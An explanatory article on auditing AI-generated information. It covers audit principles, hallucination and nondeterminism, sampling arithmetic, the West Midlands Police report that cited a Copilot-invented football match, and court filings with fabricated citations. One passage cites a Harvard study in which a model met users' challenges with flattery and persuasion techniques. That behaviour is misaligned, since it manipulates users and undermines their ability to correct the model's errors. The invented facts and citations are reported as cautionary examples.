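# Auditing AI-generated information and the processes behind it when people rely on it unchecked

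## What it means to audit an answer and the process behind it

In an audit, someone independent of the work compares evidence with criteria stated in advance and reports a finding. Accountants audit company accounts, and inspectors audit aircraft makers, railways and laboratories. The idea now also applies to the output of AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People paste text from these models into business reports, medical notes and legal documents, and organisations act on the figures and recommendations in it, often before anyone has checked them against a source. Some people use AI without knowing it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% recognised that they had.

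### The parts of an audit

ISO 9000, the international standard for quality-management vocabulary, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria (reproduced in ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways). Independence means that the auditor bears no responsibility for the activity under audit, so an employee may audit another department but not their own. The criteria define what counts as a failure and are set before the audit begins. One criterion might be that every figure in a report must match the ledger to the nearest thousand dollars. Evidence means material such as an invoice, a recording or a log, not the auditor's impression. The finding records whether the evidence met the criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) add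 a written report and a follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, proposes that auditors set the criteria themselves instead of confirming tests the company has picked.

People disagree about how much independence is enough. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take aerospace as their example. Its auditors come from outside the company, follow a traceable procedure tied to a standard, and test whole systems when that is where the faults lie. The researchers screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that look beyond the AI model to the system around it. They found large gaps between these and traditional audits, and nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

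*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats independence as a matter of degree. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on whether the auditor and the audited system share components such as the same underlying model, and on who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Shared components matter whenever an organisation uses one AI system to check another. If the checkers' misses correlate at 0.5, the paper's formula makes ten checkers equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and adding more never raises the equivalent above two. The 0.5 correlation is an assumption, but the paper also cites a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges.

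Ordinary proofreading has few of these parts. A proofreader looks for errors in spelling, grammar and consistency, usually with only the text to go on, so a false sentence in good English passes.

Benchmark testing comes closer, since a benchmark has fixed questions, known answers and a score. But it measures a model's average performance on those questions, and the person holding a report wants to know about the claims in that report. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats a benchmark as one assessment that an auditor may run during an audit. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions correct, but a user can't tell from that score whether a particular answer is correct. The labels can also mislead. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate" on the same test, 4%, but this is a percentage of the responses that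 were not correct, including refusals, rather than the share of all its answers that are false. High scores also don't reliably carry over to real tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index.

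### Output audits and process audits

An output audit checks whether what the AI system said is true and supported by evidence. It requires ground truth, which is independent evidence to judge the output against. For example, Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute tested chatbots on questions about British public services by comparing their answers with official government sources.

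A process audit checks how the output came about. It examines the model, the prompt, the sources, the tools, the records and the human decisions. It depends on provenance, the record of a claim's origin and the steps by which it reached a document.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for the northern region's sales in March, and the invoices add up to $412,000. The assistant answers $412,000, but it took the number from a forecast spreadsheet that happened to be right. An output audit compares the answer with the invoices and passes it. A process audit checks the log of files the assistant opened, finds the forecast, and reports a failure. The failure matters because the forecast may be wrong in April, and the assistant will use it again.

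Now suppose the assistant opens the correct spreadsheet, adds up the correct column, and a manager signs the result, all as company procedure requires. But a clerk had typed a $14,000 invoice as $41,000, so the assistant's total of $439,000 is $27,000 too high. A process audit that compares the steps with the procedure finds nothing wrong, while an output audit that checks the total against the invoices finds the error. A good process auditor might also object that the procedure never compares the spreadsheet with the invoices, but in practice people often notice that gap only after a wrong figure turns up.

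Financial auditors have rules for both situations. *AS 2301*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, separates tests of controls from substantive procedures. Tests of controls examine a company's procedures for preventing errors, while substantive procedures examine the figures themselves. As with the lucky forecast, auditors may not conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the figures. They must also test the figures in every significant account, however good the controls look, which is how they would find the mistyped invoice. The board also warns that when information exists only in electronic form, tests of the figures may not provide enough evidence on their own. AI output often raises this difficulty. If an assistant summarises a phone call that nobody recorded, an auditor has little to check the summary against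 and has to rely on what is known about the process.

Process records need scrutiny too, because a genuine log can cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that kept fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. In most of these cases, the reading had stopped exactly at a size limit. Each fingerprint was accurate for what the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

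### Why fluent answers can be false, and why they vary

A hallucination is content that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the two stages of model training.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits the model to patterns in a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. The paper proves that producing valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, in the sense that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements if used to sort them. The bound has correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from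 pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

In the second stage, developers train the model further, often to reduce such errors. But most of the tests they use to measure progress give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

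Researchers differ on how far anyone can fix hallucination, but whoever is right, good prose is poor evidence that a sentence is true. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that it no longer penalises admissions of uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. It also summarises evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

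The three birthdays also show a model giving different answers to one prompt. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. This should make the output repeatable, but in practice it does not. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

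Servers process requests from many users in batches, and He traced the differences between outputs to changes in batch size. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and computers round slightly differently when the order changes. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, gives the same explanation as He. When He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though they took longer to generate. Customers of a commercial model can seldom make this change, and some cannot even set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not allow it.

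An auditor therefore needs a saved copy of the original answer, because entering the prompt again may not reproduce it. One good answer also doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the charity also recorded a handful of clear inconsistencies. Disagreement between repeated answers is a useful warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a perfectly repeatable model would also repeat its false answers.

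A citation does not show that an answer is correct, since the model generates the citation too. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Two of the answers also named the wrong university. A source can also exist but be unreliable. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. A checker has to establish that the source exists, supports the claim, and is credible.

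A stated reason has the same weakness. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply is new text from the same program, and it may not describe the computation behind the original answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander put an AI agent's own account of its actions in their lowest grade of evidence. The PCAOB similarly treats asking people whether a control works as the weakest test of it, never enough alone, and carrying out the control again as the strongest. Arguing with the model can also backfire. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model replied with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

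### How oversight goes missing

Companies often answer worries about AI errors by saying there is "a human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the output before it takes effect. Sometimes no such person exists. A supplier may leave the checking to its customer while the customer assumes the supplier has done it. Axios observes that it is becoming unclear where people fit in when AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves.

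In other cases, someone is responsible for checking but doesn't do it. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Checking also uses up the time AI saves, and this verification cost (the time and money it takes to make a claim checkable, check it and establish that the check can be trusted) grows with every page.

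The hardest case to spot is a reviewer who checks an answer but cannot tell whether it is correct. The reviewer may lack the source or the expertise, or may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A careful reviewer can also verify something slightly different from the claim people will rely on, which is a failure of fidelity.

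A reviewer's signature looks the same whether they read the document closely, skimmed it or did not understand it. The PCAOB has auditors test whether a control would catch errors if competent people operated it as designed, then whether people do operate it that way and have the competence and authority to do so. To apply this to AI output, an auditor finds the reviewer's name, looks for traces of the work such as opened sources and corrections, and then tests the reviewer on documents whose errors the auditor already knows.

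### What a sample can show

Even good checking misses some errors, and those that remain after all checks are the residual error. If 5% of an assistant's statements are wrong and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, 2% of the statements are still wrong when people act on them. Accountants use a related idea, detection risk, which the audit rules in the Federal Register (2010) define as the risk that an auditor's procedures miss a significant misstatement.

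Auditors usually estimate what remains from a random sample. Suppose a share p of all items contains an error and the auditor draws n of them. Each item is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are wrong, an auditor who checks a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 items.

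When a sample does turn out spotless, the useful question is how high the error rate could still be. The usual convention takes the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the equation reduces to a rule one can apply without a calculator:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/n

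In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. Under this rule, if a sample of more than 30 items contains no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. For 100 items with no errors, the limit is about 3%, so an organisation that produces 10,000 such items a month could have about 300 faulty ones and still draw that clean sample.

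Both formulas assume that the draw is random, that errors are independent, and that the checker notices every error in the sample. A checker who notices only half of them has a 39% chance of finding something in the example above, not 63%, and the bound after a clean sample doubles to 6%. Errors from AI systems also tend to cluster, since one misread template can cause errors throughout one batch and none in the next. If a supplier switches to a new model, last month's sample is a poor guide to this month's output. The PCAOB also cautions that a larger sample does not make up for weak evidence. In the sales example, an auditor could compare 10,000 of the assistant's figures with the clerk's spreadsheet and never find the mistyped invoice.

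## A police report with a football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Maccabi's supporters could not get tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping them out. The force later defended its recommendation in a report that cited a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United, but the two clubs have never played each other. The force's intelligence manager had got the match from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds.

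Inspectors and MPs later showed that many of the report's claims were false or exaggerated, but they could trace only some of those claims to their origin because the police had kept poor records.

### How the match got into the report

In England, safety advisory groups, which include the police and other local bodies, advise councils on safety at sports grounds. The police began planning for the Villa match at the end of August, with a gold commander in charge of strategy and a silver commander in charge of tactics. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described the early steps in a letter to MPs. On 5 September the intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the result by email that day and noted it in the tactical plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at a planning meeting on 17 September.

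At that point the force expected to admit Maccabi's supporters. It changed its view after 1 October, when the head of its football unit met by video with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Some Maccabi fans had caused disorder before that match, and some local people had then attacked Israelis in the streets.

The police briefed the safety group orally on 7 October. Two days later its chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander answered by letter on 10 October. On 16 October the group heard a second oral briefing and confirmed its advice that Maccabi should get no tickets.

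The prime minister and many others criticised the decision. The chair then asked the police to put their information in writing for a meeting on 24 October, where the group would consider the question afresh. The silver commander's report for that meeting included the claim about the West Ham match. The group read this claim only after its first decision, on 16 October, so the claim cannot have influenced that decision.

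Some accounts reverse this order. According to a summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), the police used Copilot to draft the report, which then led to the ban. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) has also described the 24 October briefing as underpinning the ban.

The police had known of the supposed match since early September, so it could still have influenced them. But they were planning to admit the fans when it first appeared, and it gave them little reason to change their minds. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing before the MPs who oversee the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, read out the passage about West Ham at the hearing, and it mentioned no trouble at the match.

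### Checking the report against Dutch evidence

On 31 October 2025, the home secretary commissioned an inspection from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office is independent of the police forces it inspects. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter dated 14 January, set out his preliminary findings.

The inspection had most of the parts of an audit, including criteria, though these were looser than an accountant's. They came from the safety group's chair, who had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and from national police guidance on record-keeping. For evidence, Cooke's team collected about 200 documents from the police, the council and the Dutch police. They held 20 interviews, including with the Dutch commanders, and reviewed recordings and papers from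 four police planning meetings and two safety group meetings.

The recordings settled a dispute that written minutes had caused. The minutes of 7 October contained the phrase "in absence of intelligence", and some MPs concluded that the police had given the group no intelligence about Maccabi's fans. Guildford replied that the phrase referred only to Aston Villa's fans. Cooke's team reviewed the recording and found that the silver commander had given the group a broad range of information that day. Cooke was satisfied that the briefing contained no significant inaccuracy apart from a colleague's remark about burning flags.

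The written report was much worse. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence supported the figure, and the Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The police had run several sources together and presented the result as fact |
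| 500–600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one such flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned a single assault on one driver |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, and the people who threw him in were apparently pro-Palestinian |
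| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The West Ham claim was the easiest to check. Lord Mann told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on that date, and that Maccabi's last match in England was against Chelsea. A force that believes risky fans visited London two years ago would also normally ask London's police how they behaved, which could have revealed the mistake. When an MP asked why nobody had asked them, Guildford answered that the match was irrelevant to the report.

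Cooke compared accounts of how many officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders said 1,200, while West Midlands Police's own records of what the Dutch had told them put the number at about 2,000. The Dutch also remembered mentioning 5,000, but as the number of officers they understood had policed a match of Israel's national team in Paris. Guildford told MPs instead that 5,000 was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the whole operation over several days. Under either explanation, the police had presented 5,000 as a fact when nobody had given them that figure for Amsterdam.

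The claim about the river reversed the roles of attacker and victim. The Dutch police told Cooke's team about the fan in the canal, and official Dutch reports confirmed it. West Midlands Police had already reviewed those reports, so it had evidence against its claim before writing it down. The same was true of the officer with hearing loss.

The record was less clear on the flags. The Dutch police spoke of one flag pulled down, and the official reports contained three incidents involving flags. The Home Affairs Committee's final report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), counts two flags torn down. An auditor can reject a claim that hundreds of fans tore down flags without deciding which of these numbers is right. Cooke thought the police should simply have described the three incidents, because they were inflammatory enough.

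Guildford objected that the Dutch police were under political pressure and might have changed their story. This would be a serious problem if the inspectors had relied only on interviews in late 2025. But the mayor of Amsterdam wrote an account on 8 November 2024, within days of the Ajax match, and the Dutch justice inspectorate reported in May 2025, both before anyone knew that Maccabi would play in Birmingham. The Home Affairs Committee found that these two documents agreed with the Dutch police on the broad course of events.

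Cooke presented the eight inaccuracies as examples from a report that Guildford said was eight or nine pages long. Cooke did not say how many of the report's claims proved correct, so the examples can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Tracing the claims to their origin

The false match is the best documented of the errors. It can be traced from the search through the email, the tactical plan and the planning meeting to the final report. Even so, the force did not give MPs the correct account until January.

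On 1 December 2025 Guildford told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had done an AI search. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that on 6 January Guildford said "We do not use AI" and blamed the mistake on one person's Google search. Guildford had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but someone else from the force told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to MPs on 12 January to correct the record, and explained in the letter of 15 January that an officer had searched Google as well.

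The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not deliberately misled it. People inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by 6 January, but nobody had told the chief constable before the hearing. The committee still criticised a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked about AI five weeks earlier. The case shows why auditors need to consider whom they ask, since Guildford was the most senior witness but was repeating what others had said.

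Finding out that someone used Copilot is only part of a process audit. An auditor would also want the exact question, the answer and the web pages the answer linked to, but neither Cooke's letter nor Guildford's includes them. With the original answer, an auditor could tell whether Copilot invented the match or garbled a real web page, and whether anyone who followed its links would have seen the mistake.

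Running the search again is a poor way to find out what Copilot said the first time. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the error, and pointed out that Copilot provides linked citations and encourages users to review them. But a model's answers vary, and the web pages Copilot draws on change, so a correct answer in January 2026 is weak evidence of what Copilot said in September 2025.

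The force had even less of a record of its meeting with the Dutch police, which mattered far more to the ban. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, called the meeting the "tipping point" in the force's thinking. Nobody recorded it. The head of the football unit told MPs that it was a conversation between trusted colleagues, the kind he often held to get honest accounts. He took handwritten notes and briefed the two commanders orally by the next morning. On 9 October, eight days after the meeting, he turned the notes into an email, and he did not keep the originals.

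As a result, Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. The documents and the interviewees' accounts conflicted. Both sides accept that the Dutch commanders said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police later told MPs that they had been referring to the disorder between Maccabi fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour. The missing notes might have shown whether they made that clear at the time.

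This unrecorded conversation also took the place of better evidence, a written report that an outsider could have checked line by line. Lord Mann had written the report after visiting Amsterdam in the wake of the Ajax match, and the national football policing unit had it by June 2025. Roberts told MPs that he did not feed it into the risk assessment because the first-hand account from the Dutch police had superseded it.

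Cooke found similar problems elsewhere. The inspectors received no evidence of notes made at the time for several key documents, and officers had written records long after the events. Some material in the 24 October report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer responsible for intelligence in the operation had no part in preparing it. Mike O'Hara, the gold commander from 17 October, told MPs that staff normally assess intelligence and look for other sources to corroborate it. Skipping that step was a serious failure, but sending the report through the intelligence staff might not have been enough, because the intelligence manager had done the Copilot search and personally briefed the false match to the commanders. Someone, in any department, needed to look for a second source.

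When a process has left no record, an auditor can interview the people involved, look for copies further along the chain, or repeat the work. In Birmingham the interviews conflicted, the email was a late copy, and the repeated search proved little. Cooke could still report the missing records as a failure in themselves and compare the claims with outside evidence. That comparison is an output audit, which can be done without any notes. It can establish that nobody threw members of the public into a river as the police described, but not who first wrote the claim or why.

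### AI error and confirmation bias

In February 2026 the Home Affairs Committee reported that confidential evidence indicated some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Senior officers had then repeated them to the safety group and to MPs. The committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot, although a footnote refers to an exchange about four of the key claims (the 500–600 fans, the links to Israel's armed forces, the people in the river and the assaults on taxi drivers).

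The committee also found that some of the information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October came from an AI search. AI material had therefore reached the safety group's chair six days before the first decision, although the false claim about a West Ham match had not. The oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

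Cooke's own explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what you already believe. A good deal of evidence supports this. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous, whereas careless errors should sometimes have the opposite effect. The police had Dutch reports that contradicted some of their claims. They spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. They consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban.

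The one-sided errors are weaker evidence of bias now that some of them may have come from Copilot. If someone asked it for examples of violence by Maccabi fans, the question itself may have produced a one-sided list. If the question was neutral, the slant came from Copilot, its sources, or whoever chose what to keep. An outsider cannot tell which without the prompt and the full answer. It is equally hard to tell whether a person or Copilot introduced the claim about links to the armed forces. Cooke called it a conflation of several sources, which is an ordinary human mistake, but Copilot could also have made it, because it builds its answers by combining several sources.

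The West Ham mistake looks more like an attempt to fill a gap than a case of confirmation bias. Roberts told MPs that the national football intelligence system held no record of incidents involving Maccabi in Britain, and one MP, Paul Kohler, asked why the force had not accepted that as its answer. Lord Mann suggested to MPs that the police had fitted the evidence to a solution they wanted. O'Hara replied that the search came very early, when the force was still preparing to receive the fans, and the dates in Guildford's letter support O'Hara on this point.

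Copilot was therefore the source of the false match and of an unknown share of the Amsterdam claims, but this does not explain why the force left those claims in when it had evidence against them. Confirmation bias, which Cooke identified, is a better explanation. The committee agreed with Cooke, though it struggled to say exactly why the inaccurate account had taken hold. Automation bias may have affected the original search, but it is less likely to explain the behaviour of senior officers, because at first nobody told Guildford or O'Hara that the material came from an AI.

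Neither explanation accounts for the whole ban. In early September, the police had reliable intelligence that some local people were planning to arm themselves against the visitors. The police also expected large protests. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk and found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. The police might have recommended a ban without Copilot, but they would have had to support it with better evidence.

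### What the force and the government did next

The home secretary said on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026), and he announced his retirement that month. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended the use of Copilot. He says in Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* that the force will use it in future, but only after he is satisfied with the conclusion of the case and has wider policy and guidelines in place. More than 20 other forces were still using the tool, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*.

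A written policy may not be enough. According to a statement to the House of Commons on 26 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), West Midlands Police had been considering AI at the time but had not yet authorised it. The intelligence manager had used it anyway. The statement also described the force's broader failure to cross-check its information with other sources, "whether from AI or elsewhere".

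The government replied to the committee on 29 April. Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2026) summarises the reply as a partial acceptance of the recommendations. Officials are rewriting the guidance for safety advisory groups so that the groups can challenge evidence more strongly. The committee had criticised the Birmingham group for accepting the police's account when the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The government declined for now to create a formal route for referring contentious decisions upwards. It is waiting for the rest of the inspectorate's work before deciding whether to give some matches special national status.

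The police conduct investigation is still open. In an update on 26 August 2026, the IOPC said it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and two other senior officers may have committed misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure the report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

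## Invented references in court filings and a consultant's report

West Midlands Police gave no source for the West Ham match that a reader could look up. Lawyers and consultants normally cite cases or books that a reader can check, but AI systems invent references too. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief in an injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings, records that at least six of the cases they cited did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

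### Four questions about a reference

Fully checking a reference means confirming that the source exists, contains any quoted words, supports the claim, and is still valid. Software can do part of this.

| Question | What software can do | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Match the reference against a database of real cases or publications | Look elsewhere for anything the database lacks |
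| Is the quotation in it? | Search the full text for the quoted words | Decide whether a small difference changes the meaning |
| Does it support the claim? | Find the passage that seems most relevant | Read the passage in context and judge |
| Is it still valid? | Flag later decisions that overturned or weakened it | Decide whether they affect the point at issue |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records and offers free software for looking up citations. Hicks also describes an error that no reference check will find, an argument that cites real cases correctly but concedes a point the client did not need to give up.

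Software that looks up a case has to match the name as well as the number. In *Mata*, the citation for one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different, real case. A common name can also match unrelated cases. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a Missouri court that found two real cases called *Brown v. Smith*, neither of which had anything to do with the argument that cited the name.

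Legal databases can also include invented opinions. The judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his own decision as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, at first loaded the full text of *Varghese*, with working links to other invented cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image.

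A nearly accurate quotation can still mislead. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina dealt with a brief by Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer who wanted to keep extra documents out of a case. The brief quoted an appeals court as holding that review "is limited to" the records an agency had at the time. The appeals court had written "typically limited", in a passage explaining why judges in environmental cases often look beyond those records. A text search would have shown that the wording differed, but a checker would have had to read the passage to see that it was about the exceptions.

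Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision, to check whether a case is still valid. It doesn't show whether the case is relevant. The Missouri brief cited a real 1921 decision as authority on when a judge may rule without a jury, but the decision was about a doctor's suspended licence, and Missouri's supreme court overruled it in 1969.

### One brief taken through all four

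In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to explain a brief. The brief challenged a lower court's order that her colleague and their firm pay about $33,000 because he had barely investigated a client's claims before suing. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit's later decision, lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief.

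The court decisions on that list exist, so a lookup would have found all of them.

A text search would not have found the quotations in the sources cited for them. The brief attributed 15 of the 16 to court decisions, including four to one Supreme Court case, *Fox v. Vice*. It attributed the other to the opposing side's brief, which a checker would have had to look up in the court file because a search of case law would not have covered it.

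Someone had to read the brief and check its claims to find the other misstatements. The brief said that in *Lewis v. Brown & Root* an appeals court had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld one. It cited another case as one about penalties imposed without notice or a hearing, but that case mentioned neither. It also falsely stated that the other side had never served a formal motion for penalties. That sentence had no citation, so a tool that checks only citations would have skipped it.

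The judges did not list any overturned case among the errors, but a checker would still have had to ask whether the cited cases were still valid. The brief relied on *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision about Rule 11, the federal rule against baseless filings. A 1993 amendment made penalties under the rule optional and gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing. No court has overturned the 1990 decision, but parts of it describe the rule as it was before the amendment. Whether that matters depends on what a brief cites the case for.

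The judges then looked into how the errors arose. Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and named several websites. The judges searched the summaries on those sites and found none of the invented quotations. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500. It had already set aside the $33,000 penalty, so her side won the appeal despite the errors in the brief.

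### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Most of the growth is recent. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions counted by then dated from 2025. In Charlotin's data, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*. People without a lawyer account for more of the American cases, about 60% as of June 2026 according to UNC Law Library.

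The numbers may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. But the fall is probably smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. If the quarterly totals go by the date of the decision, then by mid-May courts had issued roughly 1,600 of the decisions now listed. The database held 1,455 at the time, so Charlotin must have found well over a hundred of them later. The totals for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

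Charlotin also labels each case by the kind of error, and the labels correspond closely to the four questions. Of the 50 entries in Charlotin's list dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 involved fabricated material, usually a case that did not exist. Misrepresented sources appeared in 16 entries, false quotations in 11, and law that was no longer valid in 2, with some entries having several labels. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also reports that fabricated citations were the most common error in the data up to December 2025.

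This ranking partly reflects how easy each error is to notice. A judge's clerk who searches for a citation and finds nothing knows at once that something is wrong, but one who finds a real case has to read perhaps 30 pages to discover that it does not support the argument. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Such errors may be much more common than their share of the database suggests.

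For the same reason, the database can't provide an error rate. With some exceptions, it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented cases with about 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. But nobody used AI in many of those cases, and nobody checked the references in most of them.

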